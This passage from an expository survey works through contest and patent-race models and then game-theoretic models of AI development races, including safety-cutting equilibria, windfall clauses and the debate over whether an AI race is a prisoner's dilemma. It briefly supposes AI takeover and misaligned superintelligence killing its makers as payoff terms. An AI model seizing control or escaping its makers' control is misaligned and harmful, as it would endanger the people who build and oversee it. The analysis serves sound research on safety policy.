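- If only one spends anything, it could win with less.
- If both spend the same positive amount, either could add a cent and take the whole prize. (At 100 each, they are both losing 50 on average and would rather drop out.)
- If neither spends anything, a cent wins.

In the mixed equilibrium, each side picks an amount at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A side that spends x wins the prize of 100 with probability x/100, so its average winnings equal its spending and its expected profit is zero. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) prove in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that this is the only equilibrium with two equal players. Together, the two sides spend the value of the prize on average, and more than that in half of all contests.

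A minimum stake hardly helps. If each side must spend either nothing or at least 20, each stays out a fifth of the time, and average total spending falls from 100 to 96. But the prize goes unclaimed the 4% of the time that neither side enters, so each side's expected payoff is still zero.

Inequality between the sides reduces spending much more. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used it to explain why few groups lobby for political favours and why those groups spend so little compared with the favours' value. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one side and 50 to the other. The weaker side stays out half the time and otherwise spends an amount between 0 and 50. The stronger side always spends an amount in that range. Total spending averages 37.5. The stronger side expects to earn 50, and the weaker side expects to earn nothing. Baye and colleagues note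 in the 1996 paper that a difference in value can also represent a difference in ability. A side that gets twice as much effort out of each euro behaves as if the prize were worth twice as much to it.

### When effort also brings the discovery forward

Effort in a Tullock contest only affects who gets a prize that exists anyway, whereas spending more on research also makes the discovery come sooner. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes one payment x at the start, which buys it a constant rate of discovery h(x). A firm that is still searching succeeds in any short time dt with probability h(x)·dt, and the first firm to succeed wins the whole prize.

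Let h(x) = x, so that each unit of spending buys one unit of discovery rate, and let V be the value of the prize on the day of the discovery. If the rival has spent e, the race is still open at time t with probability e^(−(x + e)t). Discounting at rate r shrinks the prize by a further factor of e^(−rt). Adding up over all dates gives a payoff of

V·x/(r + x + e) − x.

This is the Tullock payoff with an extra r in the denominator. Jensen compares r to the stake of a casino's "house", which may win instead of the players. The house's winnings correspond to the value the firms lose by waiting.

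Suppose V = 100 and r = 4. This discount rate is less extreme than it looks if time is measured in decades, since it is then 0.4 a year. A firm's best response x to its rival's spending e satisfies V(r + e) = (r + x + e)². With equal spending, this becomes x² − 21x − 96 = 0, so each firm spends about 24.9 and the joint payoff is 42.8.

If the firms chose total spending X jointly, they would maximize 100·X/(4 + X) − X. They would spend 16 in total, or 8 each, for a joint payoff of 64. Competition cuts the average wait from 7.5 months to 2.4 and raises the discounted value of the discovery from 80 to 92.6, but it adds 33.7 to the cost, nearly three times what the extra speed is worth to the firms.

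The two firms would have trouble agreeing to spend 8 each, because a firm whose rival spends 8 does best to spend 22.6. That raises its payoff from 32 to 42.7 and cuts the rival's to 15.1.

The waste depends on how much there is to gain from speed:

| Discount rate r | Spending of each firm in equilibrium | Joint payoff in equilibrium | Spending of each firm at the joint maximum | Joint maximum | Efficiency gap |
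|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Tullock contest) | 25 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 24.9 | 42.8 | 8 | 64 | 21.2 |
| 25 | 21.7 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 25 | 4.9 |

The firms' behaviour barely changes between the first two rows. What changes is how much of their spending does something useful.

Loury also studied entry. With r = 4, a third firm would reduce each firm's spending to 21.5 but raise the total from 49.7 to 64.6, and the joint payoff would drop to 29.6. Each additional firm brings the discovery sooner, but a new firm ignores how much its entry reduces the others' payoffs, so too many firms enter.

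### When a patent race is a Tullock contest

Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, identified conditions under which patent races and research tournaments are the same game as a Tullock-type contest. Chowdhury and Sheremeta explain that games are the same in this sense when their expected payoff functions are identical, which is a stricter condition than having the same best responses.

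For Loury's race, we can work out the conditions from the formula. Write H for the combined discovery rate, h(x) + h(e). A firm's payoff is then

[h(x)/H] · [V·H/(r + H)] − x.

The first bracket is the firm's share, as in a contest. The second is the prize, which grows with total effort because an earlier discovery is worth more today. The race is therefore a contest for this variable prize if each firm pays once at the start, its spending fixes a constant rate of discovery, and the firms' discovery times are independent. Tullock's original contest, which has a fixed prize, also requires r = 0 and h(x) = x^R.

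Results proved for one game then hold for the other. For example, if doubling a firm's spending multiplies its discovery rate by eight (R = 3) and discounting is negligible, a patent race has no pure equilibrium either. Jensen proves that both games have exactly one pure equilibrium when returns to spending are constant or diminishing, even if the players differ.

### Paying until somebody wins

In 1980, Lee and Wilde changed one assumption in Loury's model, so that firms pay for research as they go and stop paying once one of them makes the discovery. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2008), Doraszelski analyses a race of this kind in which a loser may also get something by imitating the winner.

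In the numerical version, a firm that chooses effort u has a discovery rate of u a year and running costs of u²/2 a year, and it discounts at 5%. Its best effort equals its gain from winning, which is the winner's payoff minus the value of still being in the race, since a firm that wins gives up its place in the race.

Running costs reverse a firm's reaction to a faster rival. In Loury's race with r = 4, a firm near the equilibrium spends slightly less when its rival spends more. In the version with running costs, if the loser gets nothing, a faster rival lowers the value of still searching. The firm then gains more by winning now, so it works harder, which leads its rival to work harder too.

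Doraszelski compares that case with one where imitation is free and instant:

| | Winner takes all | Free imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to winner and loser | 0.23 and 0 | 0.23 and 0.23 |
| Effort of each firm in equilibrium | 0.167 | 0.073 |
| Effort of each firm at the joint maximum | 0.085 | 0.129 |
| Average wait in equilibrium | 3 years | 6.9 years |
| Average wait at the joint maximum | 5.9 years | 3.9 years |
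| Joint payoff in equilibrium | 0.128 | 0.316 |
| Joint maximum | 0.146 | 0.333 |

With free imitation, the firms do too little research, because each would rather let the other pay for it. In general, they overspend if losing is worse than still being in the race, and underspend if losing is better. With these numbers, they switch from overspending to underspending when the loser gets about 52% of what the winner gets.

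In both Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's, past research has no effect on the current chance of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a game is "not a 'race'", since no firm can ever pull ahead. These models are therefore a poor guide to how firms behave when one is ahead, but they still show what happens when firms start from equal positions and must commit to a level of effort.

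### Splitting the prize

If the winner's prize is too large and the loser's too small, transferring part of the winner's prize to the loser can correct this. Doraszelski finds that paying 0.158 to the winner and 0.073 to the loser brings both firms to the joint maximum. These payments add up to the original prize, apart from rounding, so no one has to add money.

The same thing works in Loury's race with V = 100 and r = 4:

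| Winner's and loser's payoffs | Spending of each firm | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 24.9 | 42.8 |
| 80 and 20 | 15.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 and 40 | 8 | 64 |
| 50 and 50 | 5.1 | 61.6 |

An equal split overshoots slightly, but it is far better than giving the winner everything. The best split depends on how urgent the discovery is. It is 75 to 25 when r = 25, and it approaches an equal split as r approaches zero, because in that limit effort affects only who wins.

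### Too much research or too little

The joint payoff counts only the firms in the race. But customers often gain more from an invention than they pay for it, and other firms learn from it without paying, so a race that looks wasteful to the firms might still produce too little research for everyone else. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study by Mansfield and colleagues of 17 industrial innovations, which estimated median returns of 56% for society and 25% for the innovating firm.

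Loury's race gives an idea of how large the uncaptured benefit has to be. If the discovery is worth S to society, including the firms, the best total spending is √(S·r) − r. With r = 4, the race's total of 49.7 is exactly right when S is about 722. The race therefore does too much research unless the discovery is worth more than seven times what the winner gets. With r = 25, the race overshoots by much less to begin with, and the break-even value of S is only 187. (Mansfield's figures are rates of return, so they can't simply be put into this formula, and they come from the industries of half a century ago.)

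A discovery can also be worth more to the winner than to society. Doraszelski mentions firms that surround a core invention with further patents to keep out substitutes and improvements, and firms that build large patent portfolios that make it hard for newcomers to enter. Part of the winner's prize is then somebody else's loss, so S could be smaller than V. S could also be smaller than V if the discovery itself harms people outside the race. With r = 4, if those harms reduced S to 25, the best total spending would be 6. If they reduced S to 4 or less, it would be best for society if nobody did the research.

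## Races in which speed is bought with safety

A firm in a patent race gains speed by spending more money. An AI developer can also gain speed by skipping safety tests and precautions that slow its work. If the developer wins and its system then fails badly, its rivals suffer too.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, whatever the losers' safety levels, and otherwise causes a disaster.

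Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (If a disaster were worth 0 in the running game, the payoffs of 100 and 20 for first and second place would correspond to an enmity of 0.8.)

With two teams, the joint payoff is s + (1 − e)s = (2 − e)s. It is highest when the winner is fully safe, whichever team wins. The efficiency gap is therefore (2 − e) times the probability of disaster.

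### How far the leader has to cut its safety

Suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that one team leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win by choosing anything below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Undercutting pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

So the leader's safety level can be at most Δ/e. If its lead is at least e, it can be fully safe.

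With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the laggard could beat a fully safe leader by choosing a safety level just under 0.9, which is better for it than the 0.5 it gets from losing. The leader would then lower its own safety slightly to get back in front, the laggard would lower its safety again, and so on until the leader's safety is 0.2. At that point the laggard would have to go below 0.1 to win, and losing already gives it 0.1.

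The leader's payoff is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1, for a joint payoff of 0.3, compared with 1.5 under full safety. The leader wins the race but would have received 0.5 by losing to a fully safe rival.

### Ties and riskier equilibria

This is an equilibrium only if the laggard's safety is exactly 0.1. If it were any higher, the leader could raise its safety and still win. The two scores are therefore equal, and the leader has to win the tie. Armstrong and colleagues write that the top team always wins, but give no rule for ties. If a coin toss decided them, there would be no pure equilibrium for any lead between 0 and e, because the leader would want the highest safety level that avoids a tie and still wins, and a continuous scale has no such level. This is mostly a technicality, because if the teams can choose safety only in steps of 0.01, a leader at 0.20 and a laggard at 0.11 are in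 equilibrium even with the coin toss.

The equilibrium is also not unique, which is a bigger problem. Suppose the leader wins ties and the laggard's safety is Δ below the leader's. The leader then can't raise its safety without losing, and the laggard doesn't want to undercut as long as the leader's safety is at most Δ/e. In the example, the leader's safety can therefore be anything from 0.1 to 0.2. At the lower end, the laggard takes no precautions and the joint payoff is 0.15. The price of stability is 5 and the price of anarchy is 10.

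Even a large lead doesn't remove the riskier equilibria. When the lead is 0.6, the laggard can't undercut a fully safe leader, but by taking no precautions it can still hold the leader's safety level down to 0.6.

There is some reason to expect the safest of these equilibria. In all the others, the laggard has chosen a safety level at which it would rather lose than win. If a laggard took no precautions and won because the leader slipped, disaster would be certain, so taking none makes sense only if the laggard is sure it won't win.

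### Adding luck

Real research involves luck, and that luck determines which equilibrium to expect. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; journal version 2024) keeps the payoffs of the earlier model but sometimes lets the lower score win. If one side's score is higher by g, its odds of winning are exp(m·g) to 1, where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. Each side is equally likely to win when m = 0, and the higher score wins almost every time when m is large.

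When both sides know both capabilities, the game has exactly one pure equilibrium for every positive m. As m increases, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and the laggard's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e, which are their levels in the safest equilibrium of the race without luck.

Solving their equations for a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 gives:

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Probability of disaster |
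|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 19% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 58% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 83% |
| No luck | 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% |

When luck plays a large part, giving up safety gains little and both sides are careful. Oddly, the race in the table is slightly more dangerous at m = 100 than with no luck at all. With a little luck, the leader can't rely on winning a tie, so it gives up some safety to avoid one.

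Emery-Xu and colleagues see rising decisiveness in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The United States then spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it could ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that e had risen too, since the United States was at war with Germany by 1942.

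### When teams know less

In the versions so far, both teams know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know neither. They draw each capability uniformly at random between 0 and μ. When μ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so corner-cutting can easily decide the race.

If a team knows nothing, a pure strategy is a single safety level. Suppose that two teams both choose s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win is worth e·s more to it than a loss. But it wins half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when e·s/μ = ½, so

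s = μ/(2e),

or full safety if that is more than 1.

If a team knows only its own capability x, a pure strategy is a rule that gives a safety level for every x. Try the rule s = a·x for some fraction a. A rival with capability y then has a score of (1 − a)y, so cutting safety by ε lets the team beat rivals up to ε/(1 − a) more capable than before. The chance of meeting such a rival is ε/((1 − a)μ), and each of these extra wins is worth e·a·x. The cost is ε times the team's existing chance of winning, x/μ. Both x and μ cancel, which leaves e·a = 1 − a, and the rule is

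s = x/(1 + e),

again with a ceiling of 1. Capable teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, while weak ones gamble.

For two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chances of disaster are:

| Range of capabilities μ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know neither team's capability. At μ = 1, two such teams are fully safe. If they learn both capabilities, there is a 25% chance that the lead is 0.5 or more, in which case they stay fully safe. Otherwise safety falls, and it falls furthest when they are nearly level. Because safety can't go above 1, discovering a large lead can't make up for the safety lost when the lead is small.

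The order of the last two columns reverses as μ grows. When teams know only their own capability, the race is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. With two teams, the chance that both are below a given level falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous if the top two teams are close, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. The same reasoning explains why extra teams can lower the risk in one case and raise it in the other. With μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3% if teams know only their own capability, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. If capabilities are public, the risk rises from 9.7% to 22%, because the top two are more likely to be close.

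Luck also changes this comparison. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, however decisive the race, having no information is at least as safe as having private information, where each side knows only about itself. But public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, the switch comes at m = 6, where a side with a score lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When luck matters more than that, sides that know they are closely matched no longer cut safety sharply, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the harm of discovering a narrow one.

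So secrecy about capabilities isn't a dependable safety measure, even within these models. The clearest result in its favour needs teams that don't know how good they are themselves, which no policy is likely to achieve for long. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement would need. (In these models nobody watches a rival and responds to what it does, which matters a great deal in races played over time.)

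Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. Real programmes run tests during development, and a loser's test can go wrong too. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, then in the version where nobody knows any capability, equilibrium safety at an enmity of 0.5 is a quarter lower than when only the winner's counts. Each side still gives up the full amount of speed its own precautions require, but its rival's carelessness can undo half of what they achieve.

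### When a laggard can gamble

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a race becomes safer as the gap between the players widens. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a wider gap can make the race less safe when the players can wait.

Stafford and colleagues model two states that learn about a weapon or other technology over time, moving by chance from knowledge level 1 to level 3. In each period a state can wait, deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 can win without risk. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. They look for equilibria in pure strategies that depend only on the current knowledge levels, and report the least dangerous one when there are several.

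If enmity is high and the laggard's crude version has a fair chance of working, the laggard deploys it at once, because waiting probably means losing. If it had caught up, it could have deployed something equally strong with less risk, so a close race is safer than an unequal one in this case. If enmity is moderate, or the crude version seldom works, the laggard waits, and danger rises as it catches up, as it usually does.

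A second result in the paper is that making a technology safer can raise the chance of disaster, because states that had held back start using it. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3 and one state a level ahead, both states wait if each use of a state's strongest version carries a 22% risk of disaster. Even if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. The paper's numbers imply about a 4% chance that the race ever ends in disaster. If safety research cuts the 22% to 16%, both states deploy their strongest versions immediately and the chance rises to about 17%. Cutting the risk per use to 5%, the lowest value allowed in the model, brings the chance down only to about 5%.

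This happens near thresholds, so it isn't an argument against safety research in general. When states are already deploying the riskiest version they have, any safety improvement helps, and high enmity makes such deployment more likely.

### When the least careful player decides

If several developers deploy their systems side by side, the most reckless one can cause a catastrophe whether or not it is ahead. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses this case. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest choice. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete in a Tullock contest, with an exponent α that works like R in the last section. Player i gets πᵢ for winning and 0 for losing,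 and every player loses 1 in a catastrophe.

In any pure equilibrium, all players choose the same restrictions, even if some care much more about winning than others. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival could relax to that rival's level and improve its odds of winning without adding risk, because the rival has already created that risk. (The shared cost c cancels in the same way when a country in the running game faces an accelerating rival.) Having no restrictions is therefore always an equilibrium. Whether a stricter level is also an equilibrium depends only on the player with the most to gain from winning, because that player is the first to be tempted to loosen its restrictions.

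Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. If P is the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, N the number of players and π the highest of their stakes, then

P/(1 − P) = [(N − 1)/N²] · απ/(1 + π/N).

Suppose two players each have π = 0.1, so that winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, and α = 3. The probability of catastrophe, P, is then 6.7%, and their joint payoff is −0.04, compared with nearly 0.1 if both accepted almost no risk. Reducing one player's stake to 0.01 would leave P at 6.7%, while reducing both would lower it to 0.7%. With both stakes at 0.1 and α = 30, where a slight edge in strength nearly decides the contest, P is 42%. These figures are best cases, because every looser safety level in this example is also an equilibrium.

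Risk is highest with two players and falls as more join. With α = 3, P drops to 4.5% with five players and 2.6% with ten, because one player among many gains less from a small edge, while a catastrophe is almost as bad for it as before. A lone developer has nobody to beat and so takes no risk.

In Polborn's model, players can loosen their restrictions without spending anything. If a stronger system also cost more to build, players with much lower stakes might keep stricter restrictions than the others.

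### Racing at a loss

In a later paper, the same author reaches a different conclusion about the effect of the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it toward speed and raises the chance that AGI, when it comes, ends in doom. Firms expect to gain from AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

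A race simpler than theirs has the same features and is easy to solve. Each firm spends a share a of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its rate of discovery is proportional to a, and if it gets there first, doom follows with probability a. The first firm earns V if there is no doom, doom costs every firm D, and the firms discount the future. A firm's best choice then satisfies

V − 2a(V + D) = U,

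where U is what the firm expects from the race as a whole. The left side is the value of a little more speed to the firm if nothing else changed, and the right side is what it gives up because the race ends sooner. When U is low, a firm has less to lose by hurrying.

Setting U to zero gives a critical number of firms of 2 + V/D. Two firms therefore expect a positive payoff in this race however bad doom is. If the loss from doom is much larger than the prize, three firms are too many. For example, the critical number is 2.5 when V = 100 and D = 200. The table assumes that a firm that put everything into speed would have a rate of discovery ten times the discount rate.

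| Firms | Probability of doom | Expected payoff of each firm | Probability of doom if the firms chose jointly | Probability of doom with a tenth of the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.1% | 9.1 | 6.2% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 17.8% | −7.0 | 4.3% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 20.5% | −22.8 | 2.7% | 18.3% |

Each of the three firms expects to lose money on the race but stays in, because dropping out would be worse. A firm that dropped out would expect −28, since the other two would carry on and could still bring about doom. Dziuda gave the same reason in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), saying that firms stay in "because other firms are racing."

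The last column shows that extra resources bring AGI sooner for any number of firms, but make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical one and more dangerous when it is above. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same result in their own model. With two firms, more resources raise the value of the race, so each firm has more to lose. With three or more, they make a bad prospect arrive sooner, and each firm responds by trying harder to win. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry of two firms and safer in one of five.

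Adding firms reduces safety here but improves it in Polborn's earlier model, so the number of competitors has no fixed effect on safety. In the earlier model, the contest has a fixed date, and an extra player only lowers everyone's chance of winning. In a race against the clock, each extra firm also adds a danger that the others can't avoid by waiting, so each firm gains less from being patient.

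UChicago Harris reports that a firm can sometimes gain by publicly committing to go slower and more safely, since its rivals should then slow down too. The commitment has to be believable. In the small race with three firms, a rival that trusted a false commitment would slow down for nothing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a loss. It argues that well-designed private liability could deter them, even when the possible harm is existential. However, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms may also enter too late to maximize their joint profit, because each would rather learn from a rival's experiment than run its own.

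### Sharing the winner's gains

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety is Δ/e, so lowering enmity, e, raises safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show how firms could lower it by contract. Under a *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI firms promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits they make from AI. The clause reduces what a firm gains by coming first, rather than charging it for speed as a fee on acceleration would.

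Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives to good causes, and suppose that every firm values the donated money at 1 − w of what the same money would be worth to its owner. If the AI works, the winner's payoff is

(1 − τ) + τ(1 − w) = 1 − τw,

and a loser's is (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − w). The winner comes out ahead by (1 − τ)e instead of e. To find the *effective enmity*, divide this difference by the winner's payoff:

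(1 − τ)e/(1 − τw).

The leader's equilibrium safety is Δ divided by this number, capped at 1. With the earlier lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, if w is 0.4, a euro given away is worth 60 cents to the firms.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
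| 87% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

A pledge of 87% is the smallest that makes the leader fully safe, and the one the leader prefers. The leader gives away 87% of its profits but loses only 35% of the value of winning, because it places some value on the donations. In return, it avoids an 80% chance of disaster. The joint payoff is still below 1.5 because the firms would rather keep the money, but this figure excludes any benefit to the recipients beyond the value the firms place on the donations.

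A pledge that is too small can be worse for the leader than none. If w is 0.8, a pledge of 50% raises safety only to 0.24 and cuts the leader's payoff from 0.20 to 0.14. A pledge of 95% makes the race fully safe and gives the leader 0.24. If w is above 0.83, no pledge benefits the leader.

A leader with a lead of at least e gains nothing from the clause, because it is already fully safe and would only be giving money away. This is a reason to sign early, before anyone knows who is ahead. Bova and colleagues find that two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2 would then agree to pledge everything if w is no more than about 0.4. In a more dangerous race with μ = 1, the limit under their formula rises to 0.56, so the firms would sign even if they liked the chosen causes less than they liked seeing their rival win.

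These results depend on how strongly safety responds to enmity in the model. Safety still responds when the model includes luck. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, safety for two equally capable sides is 2/(m·e), capped at full safety, so halving the effective enmity doubles safety up to that cap.

Enforcement is a more serious worry. Bova and colleagues concede that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. They suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed, so that nobody risks being the only one bound by it. Requiring every signature is sensible if any developer can cause the disaster. In Polborn's model, where the player with the most to gain sets the level of risk for everyone, a single holdout with as much to gain as anyone else would leave the risk unchanged.

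## Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem

A windfall clause changes what a firm gains by winning. Writers on AI races disagree about whether an agreement to slow down has to change anyone's payoffs at all. In a prisoner's dilemma it does, because each side would rather race even if it knew that the other had stopped. In a coordination game, a side that knew this would rather stop too, so the agreement only has to make both sides confident enough. (Game theorists often call this kind of coordination game a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but who will run after a hare if they expect the others to leave. Some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma.)

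Nearly everyone involved thinks that restraint by both sides is better than a race, and most think that a side does better to race if its rival is racing. The two camps disagree about whether a side does better by racing alone than under joint restraint. In the running game, it does when the shared cost c is 10 but not when c is 25.

### The case for a dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Aschenbrenner argues that governments alert enough to take AI safety seriously will also realise that falling a few months behind could put them behind for good. Any arms control agreement would then be "extremely unstable", because either side could break out of it, set off an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at an accelerating rate)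 and gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner adds that climate treaties have gone badly even though they were a far easier problem.

The passage mentions both an incentive to break out and a fear that the other side will. Only the incentive makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, because the fear also exists in a coordination game, where good information about the rival can remove it.

The same post quotes Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, and the loser has no chance to retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

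*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, also presents a formal dilemma of this kind. In its first game, mutual cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Only the last extension, which adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment, and proliferation, can create conditions for cooperation. The first game omits those risks, so it can't show whether they are large enough to change the equilibrium.

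### Arguments that racing alone doesn't pay

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of the argument for racing but draws the opposite conclusion. The premises are that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. If the project succeeds, a system able to defeat a great power's army could also kill its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. A state that only wants to survive would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

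Their payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for a side that holds back alone. (The printed table lists the column player's payoff first, and anyone who reads it the usual way will find restraint dominant.)

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule was reasonable, but objects that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. It adds that Aschenbrenner seems to assume both that China would not start a preventive war and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. Both objections lower the disputed payoff, which is the payoff from racing alone.

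Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and correct its payoffs in two steps:

| | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing argument | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead brings domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first correction makes a race more wasteful but leaves it a prisoner's dilemma, since racing still pays 4 rather than 3 against a rival who shows restraint, and 1 rather than 0 against one who races. The second allows that a rival one step behind could defend itself, steal the leading model or sabotage the project. Racing and restraint then pay the same against a rival who shows restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But it is still weakly dominant, because it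 pays more against a rival who races. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium here only because of the tie, as mutual Baseline is in the running game when c is exactly 16. Any small gain from racing would end that equilibrium.

The dangers they list would justify going further, because an AI takeover threatens a lone racer too. If that threat lowered the lone racer's payoff to 2, the game would be a proper coordination game.

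They also argue that a rival's choice isn't fixed, because a state that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary. In mid-2025 they thought the race to AGI had not yet begun, partly because researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many leading models were open. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

### How likely doom has to be

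*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted in August 2026, turns the dispute into a calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens, and both get 0. A side that builds alone wins W if its AI is aligned and suffers D, a negative number, if it isn't. Let P be the chance of doom. Building alone is then worth

(1 − P)W − P|D|.

Pausing is a best response to a rival that pauses when this is zero or less, which means

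P ≥ W/(W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover probability of doom, but above it, both sides pausing and both sides building are equilibria. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

The post's test resembles RAND's, which compares the speed gain k with the shared cost c, but the two treat mutual restraint differently. In the RAND race somebody always builds AGI, and a lone accelerator's gain depends on how much worse second place is than first. In the post, nobody builds during a mutual pause, and a side that breaks it is certain to end in either victory or doom, so how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the comparison.

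Lowering the payoff for losing can therefore turn RAND's coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it cannot do the same to the post's coordination game. In the running game with c = 25, second place is worth 20. If it were worth less than −25, k would exceed 25 and the game would become a dilemma.

The post uses nuclear weapons to show how one technology can produce both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination problem. Suppose building them costs 1 and a country that alone has them can take 2 from its rival. Building is dominant because it gains a country 1 if its rival is unarmed and reduces its loss from 2 to 1 if its rival is armed. Using the weapons is a coordination problem when both sides can retaliate. In the post's example, a country gets 0 if neither strikes and −2 if it alone strikes. If its rival strikes, it gets −4 by striking as well and −5 by refraining. Each side therefore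 wants to strike only if it expects the other to. The post argues that building superintelligence resembles the decision to use nuclear weapons.

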